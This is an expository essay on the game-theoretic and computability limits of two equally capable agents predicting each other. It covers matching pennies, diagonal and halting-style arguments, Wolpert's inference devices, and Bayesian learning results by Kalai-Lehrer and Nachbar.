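# Predicting an opponent that reasons as well as you do: limits, partial solutions and what they mean for AI

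## Two agents that can each reason as well as the other

Game theory is the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people, firms or machines decide. An agent in such a situation usually has to predict the others while they are predicting it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the fundamental idea of the field is that each agent should take into account the deliberations of opponents who are taking its own into account. An agent that reasons much better than its opponent can sometimes work through everything the opponent will think and act on the result, but an agent facing an equal cannot. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have worked on the case of equals for decades. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls consistent mutual prediction a central problem for AI systems that learn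 alongside one another.

### One round of matching pennies

Two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the coins match, one player (the Matcher) wins a dollar from the other (the Mismatcher). If they differ, the Mismatcher wins a dollar from the Matcher. The players could be two copies of the same deterministic program, each told which role it has and given the other's full source code. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses nearly this set-up and allows both sides unlimited computing power. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that two programs can contain each other's code, so neither copy lacks any fact about the other.

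Suppose the Matcher is going to play heads. The Mismatcher works this out from the code and plays tails. But the Matcher has the code too, so it predicts tails and plays tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing that the Matcher is going to play tails leads to the same contradiction.

If the Matcher and the Mismatcher each try to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes, because the Matcher starts the Mismatcher's code, which starts the Matcher's code, and so on without end. More computing power does not help. A program that runs its opponent to the end and then makes its own move takes more steps than the opponent, and two programs cannot each take more steps than the other. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who wrote in 1987 that a universal machine can predict the opposing machine, but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly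 and simultaneously participate in the action" of the game.

This chain, "I predict that you predict that I predict...", is the regress. The step count applies only when a program predicts its opponent by running the opponent's code. A program can sometimes predict another more quickly, such as by proving something about its code, and some of the positive results for equally capable agents depend on this. In matching pennies, no shortcut lets both players predict correctly, because the contradiction arises however they reach their predictions.

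A programmer can cut off the regress by giving each program a fixed depth. A program of depth 0 plays heads, and a program of depth 1 or more plays its best reply to an opponent one level shallower. Two copies of equal depth then play as follows.

| Depth of both programs | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | Matcher |
| 1 | heads | tails | Mismatcher |
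| 2 | tails | tails | Matcher |
| 3 | tails | heads | Mismatcher |
| 4 | heads | heads | Matcher |

From depth 4 the pattern repeats. At every depth above 0, exactly one of the two predictions is right, and which one depends on whether an arbitrary cut-off is odd or even. Each program has predicted an opponent that reasons one level less deeply than the one it faces. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, state the general rule that a player who models an opponent's *m* steps of reasoning must be able to do at least *m* + 1 steps. Two players therefore cannot both be one step ahead of each other. Level-k models of human play avoid the difficulty by assuming that each player believes the others reason less deeply.

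People run into the regress as well. Halevy and colleagues had participants value two games, one in which being able to model the opponent helps and another in which the opponent has an obviously best move, so little modelling is needed. Among participants who believed their opponents to be rational, 64% behaved as though they could not model them. One wrote that "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum". Real reasoners do stop somewhere, if only through exhaustion. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) offers a model in which the chain of reasoning ends as the players use up their capacity to process information. But the stopping point then depends on the player's resources, and reaching it does not make the prediction correct.

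### Deductive power

So far "equal" has meant "identical", which is too narrow. An agent's deductive power is what it can work out about an opponent, and it depends on the agent's axioms or model class, its computing budget, and its information about the opponent. Two agents can be equal in one of these and differ in another.

Two observers with the same computer and the same code to read can differ in what they can predict if they reason by proof from different axioms. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot defects against DefectBot, which always defects, but an observer who reasons only in Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent,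 it would prove everything, including the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. The observer would have to rule this out first, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An observer who also has the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom can prove that FairBot defects.

For an agent that learns from experience, the counterpart of axioms is its model class, the set of strategies it considers possible. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, describe two short-sighted players in repeated matching pennies, neither of whom knows how much the other values the prizes. Each assumes that the other plays heads with a fixed, unknown probability, and updates its estimate of that probability after every round. The estimates almost never leave a player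 exactly indifferent, so each plays heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Neither player's behavior fits the other's model class, so both are wrong even though they are equally matched.

An agent's computing budget can be a limit on time, memory or proof length. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof, within a set number of characters, that its opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because even the simple proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With the same axioms and information but a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects. A small budget can also prevent cooperation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016)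 points out that a FairBot with too short a limit defects even against a program that always cooperates. When a search ends without an answer, the agent's default action can decide the outcome of the game.

The value of extra computing power depends on the opponent. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang compare players in endlessly repeated matching pennies, including finite automata, which are machines whose only memory is a limited number of internal states. They prove that a single strategy, running in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time, learns to play optimally against every deterministic finite automaton. The result does not extend to automata that can toss coins, since there is a randomising automaton against which no strategy is optimal, however much computing power it uses.

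Choosing a strategy can also take more computational power than carrying it out. Nachbar and Zame note in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, though there may be no automaton that can find it. An agent can therefore be the same kind of machine as its opponent and still be unable to work out the best reply to it.

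The easiest way to make two equally good reasoners unequal is to give one of them more information. If only the Matcher in the opening example gets the source code, and the Mismatcher's program halts without consulting the Matcher's code, the Matcher can run that program, see the move and win every time, even though the two copies have the same axioms and reason equally well. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its model by specifying separately what each player's program learns about the other.

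Two agents are peers when they have equal deductive power, meaning axioms or model classes of the same strength, equal computing budgets, and the same kind of information about each other. Real pairs of agents will rarely match this closely. An agent that hopes to simulate its opponent needs a large enough lead to run the opponent's whole computation and still have time to act.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and mixed strategies

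These are the payoffs for matching pennies, as given by Fortnow and Whang. The Matcher chooses the row, and the first number in each cell is the Matcher's payoff.

| | Mismatcher: heads | Mismatcher: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Matcher: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. Suppose the Matcher believes that the Mismatcher will play heads with probability *q*. The Matcher's expected payoff is then *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. The best response is therefore always to play heads if *q* is even slightly above one half, and tails if it is even slightly below. The two are equally good only when *q* is one half.

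A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Foster and Young explain that rational players who predict each other's strategies correctly, and best-respond to those predictions, are in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, no pair of definite moves is a Nash equilibrium, because in every cell of the table one player would gain by switching.

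The solution is a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, defined equilibrium for such strategies and proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one such equilibrium. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads with probability one half, and each has an average gain of zero.

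This equilibrium specifies which beliefs would be consistent, but not how two programs could arrive at them. A deterministic program needs an outside source of randomness to toss a coin. Each player is also indifferent between heads and tails at the equilibrium, so its payoffs give it no reason to choose the 50–50 mixture over anything else.

The other game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Critch uses.

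| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Defecting is therefore the best response to any belief about the other's choice, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses different payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0), but their order is the same, so the argument does not change.

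In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can best-respond without predicting what the other will do. Prediction becomes useful when a player can make its cooperation conditional on what it finds out about the other. This makes program equilibrium possible, which is a Nash equilibrium of a game where each player chooses a program that can read the other's program.

### What the predictor knows and what it needs

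A predictor may see only how its opponent behaved in earlier rounds, not what produced that behaviour. People and firms are usually in this position when they face a rival, and so is the predictor in Foster and Young's example of the biased coins.

An agent may also be able to read its opponent's code. Critch remarks that this is an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computer systems. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) puts this into practice. Language models write strategies as Python programs, and each program receives the other's source before play. Having the code does not remove the regress, as the opening example showed.

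A predictor may also know only how similar the opponent is to itself. Meulemans and colleagues list two ways agents can come to be similar. They may share an origin, such as the same base model, or they may have independently arrived at similar solutions to a similar task. Barasz and colleagues quote J. V. Howard's account of an old argument for relying on similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the argument, two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same answer, just as two good students do when given the same sum. You will therefore do whatever I do, and since we each get 2 if we both cooperate but only 1 if we both defect, I should cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers disagree about this because my choice may be evidence of yours without influencing it, and decision theories differ over whether such evidence should count. In any case,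 the argument does not carry over to matching pennies, because the players have opposite interests and the same reasoning need not lead them to the same choice.

An agent might have only partial access to its opponent, such as being able to question a copy of it without seeing inside. Duclaux and colleagues cover every level of access by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. With full access the distribution puts all its probability on the true program, and with no access it is the same whoever the opponent is.

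Standards for successful prediction also vary. The strictest is to predict the exact action, which the two copies in matching pennies cannot both do. A weaker one is to assign the correct probability to each action. Two players who each know that the other is tossing a fair coin meet this weaker standard, though neither can predict the other's next toss.

An agent can also secure a good outcome without predicting its opponent. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies has an expected payoff of zero against any opponent, even a far more intelligent one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees a payoff of at least 1. An unexploitable program, which never cooperates while its opponent defects, has the same guarantee and may also be able to get the 2 that comes from mutual cooperation.

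The theorems about peers differ mainly in which of these situations and aims they assume, which is why they can seem to contradict one another. The diagonal argument rules out a predictor that is right about the exact action of every program, because some program can consult the prediction about itself and do the opposite. Foster and Young's players see only past behaviour, and in some games they never learn the correct probabilities of their opponents' actions. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents do get the probabilities right, but they can ask an idealised device about each other's programs. Critch's programs read each other's code and aim at mutual cooperation, which they can reach without being able to predict every possible opponent.

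## Why no program can predict every program as powerful as itself

In matching pennies, two copies of one program cannot both predict each other, because the Mismatcher gains by doing the opposite of whatever the Matcher expects. The diagonal argument extends this to prediction in general. Given any proposed predictor, it provides a way to write a program that the predictor gets wrong.

### The contrarian program

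Suppose that a program P can read the source code of any program that plays heads or tails, and always stops with a correct prediction. A programmer could then write a second program, the contrarian C, which works as follows.

1. C produces a copy of its own source code.
2. C runs P on that copy and waits for the answer.
3. C plays tails if P's answer is heads, and heads if P's answer is tails.

P is wrong about C either way, so no such P exists.

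Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result of computability theory, guarantees that C can get a copy of its own code without storing the whole text, which would make it longer than itself. Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Constraints in Games*, describes a program that stores the text of its last three commands and has a rule for checking the command that stores them. This is enough for it to recognise its own code, so it can find a copy by going through a list of all programs until it reaches itself.

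The argument works only if P answers every time and gives the same answer when C runs it as when anyone else does. C must also be able to run P with time left to move, and must be one of the programs P is supposed to predict.

If P is allowed to run forever without answering, the argument takes the form of Turing's halting problem. Vladimir Nesov puts it in terms of agents in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). A Universal Predictor would determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. An agent can simulate the Predictor on itself, then stop if the answer is "runs forever" and run forever if the answer is "stops". For moves in a game, Rubinstein describes a program that runs its opponent's code and, if that code ever produces a move, changes its own move to make the opponent's prediction wrong. Against this program, a predictor either answers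 wrongly or never answers.

### The argument with a time limit

Suppose P always answers within 1,000 steps, and running P inside C takes no longer than running it alone. If C needs another 30 steps to copy its own code and play the opposite of P's prediction, it finishes within 1,030 steps, and P predicts its move incorrectly. A better predictor with 1,100 steps can run this C to the end and predict its move correctly, but a new contrarian with 1,130 steps defeats that predictor. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* makes the same point about universal predictors, which are always too slow for some tasks, including predicting their own actions.

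*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of this kind for any deterministic predictor with a fixed limit on its running time. It also proposes a laboratory version. A single photon enters an interferometer, which splits the photon's path in two and recombines it, and the predictor forecasts which of two detectors will click. A controller runs the predictor on a description of the experiment, then adjusts one path so that the other detector clicks. In the ideal device, the outcome doesn't depend on quantum randomness, because the controller's setting determines which detector clicks.

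If both programs must stop at exactly 1,000 steps, C runs out of time 30 steps before it can finish, so it cannot act on P's answer. P has the same problem if it works by running C in full, because it also needs a few steps to report its prediction. C therefore does not refute a predictor with exactly the same limit. That predictor could still be wrong, though, because it would need a shortcut to work out what some 1,000-step programs do.

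A program needs only slightly more time than its opponents to predict them all. Aaronson (2013) points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that a program taking about *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 0.14% more steps, ignoring constant factors. Most people also mean something looser than exact equality when they call two reasoners equal. If "equal" means only that both programs run in polynomial time, a contrarian built on a polynomial-time predictor is still its equal despite the extra 30 steps, so no polynomial-time program can predict all the others.

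### Can both sides have enough time?

Philosophers argued about a human version of the contrarian in the 1960s. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a rational person with at least two options who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about any difference between the options. This person also knows what data the predictor has and can work out everything that follows from it before choosing.

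Suppose the data correctly imply that the chooser will take a certain option. The chooser can draw the same conclusion from the same data and will then take another option, which contradicts the supposition. The data must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. People already knew that publishing a forecast can make it fail, as when a poll changes how people vote. Scriven's chooser can work out the forecast without hearing it, so keeping it secret does not help. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," he wrote. He thought the argument applied to computers too, because it is easy to program one to try to defy a predictor.

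In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson reply that Scriven tacitly assumed both the predictor and the chooser have enough time to finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough time to make its prediction properly, and the chooser, whom they call the avoider, needs enough time to reproduce that prediction and defy it. But the time each one needs depends on how much calculation the other does. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and see no reason to accept it.

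The 1,000-step example supports Lewis and Richardson, at least where each side works by running the other. If the avoider has the longer budget, it can finish, but the predictor has to guess. If the predictor has the longer budget, the avoider never learns the prediction and so cannot defy it. No pair of budgets lets both finish. Lewis and Richardson suggest that people accept the premise because it is ambiguous. For any given avoider, some predictor could do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, some avoider could, but it does not follow that a predictor and an avoider could both do enough against each other.

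They also consider an avoider with no deadline, which can put off its choice until it has finished calculating. If the avoider can calculate without limit, so can the predictor, and then neither ever stops. The predictor also can't succeed by working out its answer and then reversing it, because the avoider reproduces the final answer, however many reversals it involves, and does the opposite.

Lewis and Richardson are right that Scriven did not find a person whom nobody could predict. But they accept that for every predictor there is some avoider it cannot predict, which is what the diagonal argument proves. Scriven compared his result to Gödel's theorem, in which each stronger system of axioms has a new unprovable statement. On that reading, the two sides mostly disagree about whether to call a limit that changes with the predictor "essential unpredictability". For an agent facing its peers,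 this limit is the one that matters, because the agent cannot count on having more time than they do.

### Binmore's Turing-machine players

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, brought the problem into game theory by treating players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each machine can read a full description of its opponent. Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, report that Binmore took the resulting regress to show that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal". Their own model of reasoning avoids the regress by not requiring players to establish, for every strategy, whether it is rationally permissible.

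Rubinstein asks whether one machine could still give a best response to every possible opponent. Since a machine may never stop, he has to add a default action for the player to take in that case. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option, *a* or *b*, but disagree about which is better. Suppose both have *b* as their default. One player can use a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its move. If the opponent's program never stops, neither does the copying program, so both play *b*, and each has given a best response to the other.

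The same program works for the Matcher in matching pennies if both players default to heads. An opponent that tries to run the Matcher's program starts an endless loop, both coins come up heads, and the Matcher wins. The Mismatcher has no such program, since it would need to beat this Matcher. With unlimited computing power, the winner can depend on the rule for programs that never finish, much as the winner between the fixed-depth programs depended on whether the depth was odd or even. Rubinstein calls his default rule arbitrary. He also doubts that the lack of a perfectly rational machine matters much, and thinks ordinary limits on time, size and observation cause the more interesting difficulties.

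### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that even using hardware more powerful than a Turing machine would not avoid these results. His theorem is about "inference devices", which can be computers, measuring instruments or scientists using either. A device has a setup, such as the program and question that a scientist enters, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

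Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. His proof uses *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ for the two devices' conclusions, with 1 for yes and −1 for no.

- If device 1 infers device 2, some setup makes it answer "Is your conclusion yes?" correctly, which guarantees *Y*₁ = *Y*₂.
- If device 2 infers device 1, some setup makes it answer "Is your conclusion no?" correctly, which guarantees *Y*₂ = −*Y*₁.
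- Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur together. Then *Y*₁ = −*Y*₁, which is impossible for a number that is either 1 or −1.

In effect, device 1 is the Matcher and device 2 is the Mismatcher. The theorem holds under any laws of physics and whether the prediction comes before or after the event, but it requires the two setups to be independent. Wolpert notes that devices that are not distinguishable can sometimes infer each other, so agents whose starting states constrain one another may fall outside the theorem.

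His definition of inference is also demanding, because a device must be able to answer every question about the other's conclusion, whatever the other is doing. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that both devices will answer correctly, so both can still be right on a particular occasion. For example, if each device is set to determine whether the other's conclusion is yes, and both conclude yes, both are right.

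Inference in one direction is possible, and for any quantity there is some device that infers it. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can reproduce another's conclusion for every setup the other might have. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) includes the same result.

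### What the contrarian needs

The diagonal argument proves that every predictor is wrong about at least one program, but it doesn't show how many. A predictor could be right about nearly all the peers it encounters, and the program that one predictor gets wrong may be easy for another to predict.

The contrarian needs access to the predictor. Hiding the prediction doesn't stop a contrarian that can calculate it, but hiding the predictor's code or data can. Nesov notes that an agent can use the diagonal method only against predictors it can simulate in enough detail. Wani and colleagues suggest building "Gödel-safe" control systems. Such a system may record a description of the current experiment, audit it, or use it to set up later runs, but no analysis of that description can affect the outcome of the same run. This removes the contradiction by excluding contrarians, but it somewhat limits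 what the system can do and doesn't make any predictor accurate.

Even with full access, a contrarian cannot always prove every predictor wrong. Scriven observes that a chooser with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions. If one predictor picks heads and another picks tails, one of them will be right.

The contrarian must also behave as though it wants to be unpredictable. Scriven accepts that his argument does not cover compulsive people or rational benevolent ones, whose behaviour may be predictable even when they know the prediction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program that defied every prediction would lose the chance to cooperate. Nesov thinks an agent in that game should make it hard to prove that it will cooperate, but leave it possible to prove that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. The opponent's cooperation then depends on the agent's.

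Randomising doesn't help the predictor much. Suppose P answers heads with probability *p*, using a private coin that C cannot see. C can still work out *p* from the code and play whichever move P is less likely to name. P is then right with a probability of at most one half, which is no better than guessing. The chooser can also randomise, but a random choice among *n* options still matches the prediction one time in *n*. Scriven therefore calculates that a chooser who can reproduce the prediction, and so avoid it, gains *u*/*n* over choosing at random, where *u* is the value of surprise. If surprise is worth $100, the gain is $50 with two options and $1 with a hundred.

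A predictor that gives probabilities is harder to defeat, but Scriven argues that choosers can falsify its forecasts too. If it forecasts that they will choose from a certain half of the options *r*% of the time, they can do so (100 − *r*)% of the time instead. This method fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast then comes true. Choosers would have to do something else, such as always choosing from the same half.

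Whether a correct forecast exists depends on how the predicted behaviour responds to it. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that remains true after voters react to it. Scriven replies that this can fail if the reaction is sudden. Suppose a candidate has 52% support, but supporters making up 5% of the electorate will desert if a poll forecasts a win. A forecast above 50% produces a vote of 47%, and a forecast below 50% produces a vote of 52%, so no published figure comes true. If support fell gradually as the forecast rose, some figure would be correct.

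In matching pennies, a player's best response jumps in the same way at the point where the player is indifferent between heads and tails. Reflective oracles randomise at such points, which lets equally powerful players assign correct probabilities to each other's moves. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because it concerns definite predictions of definite moves.

### When only one side can model the other

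When two agents differ in ability, the stronger one can always do the opposite of what the weaker one predicts. *Diagonalization* (Habryka, 2025) uses "diagonalizing" for what an agent does to a weaker opponent that it can model but that cannot model it. In the extreme case, the stronger agent can easily predict everything the weaker one will do, including how it will react to being predicted. The stronger agent can then treat the weaker one like any other part of its environment, test possible actions against its model and choose the one with the best result.

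Two agents cannot predict each other when at least one of them can consult the prediction of its own behavior and gains by defying it, as in a contest like matching pennies. Habryka makes the broader claim that if one agent can predict another, the other cannot predict it in return. This is too strong, since two programs that always cooperate can easily predict each other.

To exploit its opponent in this way, the stronger agent has to gather information about how the opponent works, use it to model and predict the opponent's behaviour, and find an action that reliably produces the response it wants. Habryka suggests that the weaker agent can interfere by removing hostile agents from its surroundings so that they learn less about it, behaving erratically so that it is harder to model, or ignoring channels of information that the opponent controls so that the opponent has fewer ways to steer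 it. If none of this works, the weaker agent can fall back on minimax, which means choosing the strategy whose worst outcome is least bad. In matching pennies that means tossing a coin, which protects the weaker agent as long as the toss stays private. Habryka admits that the model is messy and leaves out other agents, such as auditors, who could help the weaker side.

Being the better predictor can also be a disadvantage. Nesov discusses a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one box or two. The first box always holds $1,000, and the second holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the agent is much more powerful than the predictor and can simulate it. Whatever the simulation shows, the agent gains an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent ends up with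 $1,000. Nesov tentatively suggests that the agent decide before simulating the predictor, so that its decision is simple enough to predict. He left proving that this works as an open problem.

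## Why rational players may never learn to predict each other

A contrarian program defeats its predictor by running the predictor's code. Players who see only each other's past moves cannot do that, but if they play repeatedly, each could in principle learn from those moves to predict the other well. Whether they succeed depends largely on which strategies each player considered possible before the first round.

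### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who repeat a game forever, see every move and know their own payoffs. A strategy gives the probability of each move after every possible history of play. Each player starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over its opponent's possible strategies. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule after every round and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

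A player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent uses. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if every player's prior meets this condition, the players' forecasts become accurate and play comes arbitrarily close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. An accurate forecast gives the right probabilities for the opponent's moves without necessarily predicting the exact move.

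A tiny prior probability on the truth is enough for a player to learn it, because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose the Mismatcher always plays heads, but the Matcher starts out 99.9% sure that the Mismatcher tosses a fair coin and gives "always heads" the other 0.1%. Every head doubles the odds in favour of "always heads". After 10 rounds the two hypotheses are about equally likely, and after 20 "always heads" is ahead by about 1,000 to 1. If the Matcher had given "always heads" a probability of zero, that probability would have stayed at zero however many heads came up.

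The proof requires a slightly weaker assumption than a grain of truth. According to *Belief Learning*, a short survey of this literature, a player only has to give positive probability to every set of possible courses of play that has positive probability under the players' actual strategies.

Kalai and Lehrer's example is the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) work through again in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player considers only "grim trigger" strategies possible. Such a strategy cooperates up to some round *t*, or until either player defects if that happens sooner, and then defects forever. *t* can be infinite, and the prior gives every value positive probability.

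Once anyone has defected, a player with these beliefs expects the opponent to defect forever, and so does the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first. Suppose the player is almost sure that the opponent will defect first in round 10. If the player cares enough about the future, its best plan is to cooperate for eight rounds and defect from round 9, which earns 3 instead of 2 in round 9 and avoids a payoff of 0 in round 10. This plan is also a grim trigger strategy. Whatever probabilities the players start with, each player's best response is a strategy the other considers possible, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

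The theorem has limits even when its condition holds. A repeated game can have many equilibria, and some look nothing like an equilibrium of a single round. Players' forecasts also need to be right only about what actually happens. *Belief Learning* points out that a player can be wrong forever about how the opponent would react to a move that nobody makes, so two players who always cooperate may never learn how the other would respond to a defection. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that in games with a long but finite number of rounds, the same condition does not guarantee play close to an equilibrium.

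### Best responses that the opponent did not expect

A player cannot guarantee a grain of truth by considering every possible strategy. By the diagonal argument, any rule for forecasting the next move is badly wrong about some strategy. Every player therefore has to leave some strategies out, and the opponent's best response may be one of them.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that in many repeated games, if the players best-respond to beliefs that are diverse in a certain sense, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not play.

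Foster and Young's players with the biased coins are a simple case, because each is sure that the other is tossing a coin and neither is. Letting the players consider a richer class of strategies does not help. Suppose each believes that the other reacts only to the last *k* rounds. To learn how the other reacts to each pattern of *k* rounds, a player has to keep a tally over the whole game, and if it acts on that tally, its own choices depend on more than the last *k* rounds. Nachbar explains that, in general, a best response must be flexible enough to use whatever the player has learned, which makes it more complicated than the strategies the player was learning about. Each player therefore acts as though it were more sophisticated than the other, which cannot be true of both.

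The same thing happens if each player thinks its opponent could be any finite automaton. Each automaton has a best reply that is also a finite automaton, but a player that does not know which automaton it faces, and can learn to predict all of them, needs a strategy that no finite automaton can carry out.

Allowing one player more complex strategies than the other does not solve the problem for both players either. Nachbar considers a case in which one player is limited to automata and the other can use any computer program. The first player then has to learn about opponents more complicated than itself, and no automaton is a best response to such beliefs.

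### Four demands that conflict

Nachbar gave the result a more general form in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005). Suppose each player has a set of strategies that it considers possible for the other. In many games, no pair of sets and beliefs can meet all of these demands:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: if one player's set contains a deterministic strategy, the other's contains one that answers it by any fixed rule, such as "always the same side of the coin" or "always the other side".
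- Purity: for every strategy in a set that randomises, the set also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Consistency: each player has a best response, or very nearly a best response, among the strategies that the other considers possible for it.

The second demand requires a cautious player who thinks its opponent may be running a certain program to also allow for the same program with heads and tails swapped. It also requires that, if the players are alike, each should consider the same kinds of program possible for the other. Any set of programs defined by the same complexity limit for both players meets both this demand and purity, so the two demands are a natural starting point for peers.

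The four demands conflict in matching pennies. Suppose the Matcher has a best response among the strategies that the Mismatcher considers possible. If this strategy randomises, purity guarantees that there is a deterministic one that is also a best response, because a rational player only randomises between moves it values equally. Caution and symmetry then require the Matcher to consider it possible that the Mismatcher is using the strategy that plays the opposite side to this deterministic strategy every time, which Nachbar calls an "evil twin".

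If the Mismatcher uses the evil twin, learnability implies that the Matcher comes to predict its moves. The Matcher then expects to lose almost every round if it keeps to its strategy, although it could average zero by tossing a coin. It had considered this opponent possible, so a best response would have allowed for it. The Matcher's strategy was therefore not a best response, and consistency fails.

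Any three of the demands can hold without the fourth, as these examples show.

| Demand given up | What the players believe |
|---|---|
| Learnability | In any game, each considers every strategy possible |
| Caution and symmetry | In the Battle of the Sexes, each is certain that the other always plays *a* |
| Purity | In matching pennies, each is certain that the other always tosses a fair coin |
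| Consistency | In matching pennies, each is certain that the other tosses a coin of unknown bias |

The beliefs in the second and third rows are correct only because they already describe an equilibrium, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was supposed to explain how players reach one by learning. Nachbar concludes that players who both predict well and best-respond must have done much of their coordinating before the first round.

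The theorem applies, however patient the players are, to games in which the most a player can guarantee itself without randomizing is less than the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to. In matching pennies these amounts are −1 and 0. Rock-paper-scissors and the Battle of the Sexes also qualify. If the players care little about the future, the theorem applies to any game in which neither has a move that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. It does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an impatient player can defect in every round without predicting anything.

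Learnability may be too strong a requirement. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players only need to learn to predict an opponent that is itself best-responding. He describes a game in which both players get nothing unless they choose different moves. If one player always plays heads, its evil twin also plays heads, and both get nothing forever. A twin that hurts itself this much is not a rational opponent, so a player doesn't need to be able to predict it. Under this weaker requirement, the theorem no longer applies to many coordination games. It still applies to matching pennies, because the evil twin wins every round of that game.

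Norman's objection therefore narrows the result to games that are closer to pure conflict. In those games, some other demand must be dropped. A construction first published in 2016, which Wyeth and colleagues have since extended, drops purity and uses reflective oracles to keep the other three. *Fixed points in mortal population games* instead proposes infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can have a partial model of its opponent.

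### Players who are almost never indifferent

Nachbar's theorem restricts what players can believe, but some specially chosen beliefs still let them learn to predict each other. Foster and Young found that in some games no beliefs allow this if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner a treat. The Mismatcher buys the Matcher an ice cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. The Matcher buys the Mismatcher a Coke if only the Matcher's coin shows heads and a bag of chips if only the Mismatcher's does. Each player knows its own tastes but not the other's.

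Suppose the Mismatcher has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, starting with tails. The Matcher expects tails in round 11, so it plays tails. But a Mismatcher that predicts well will expect this and play heads, which leads to the same loop as in the opening example. Both forecasts can be right only if at least one player randomises and the other forecasts the probabilities correctly.

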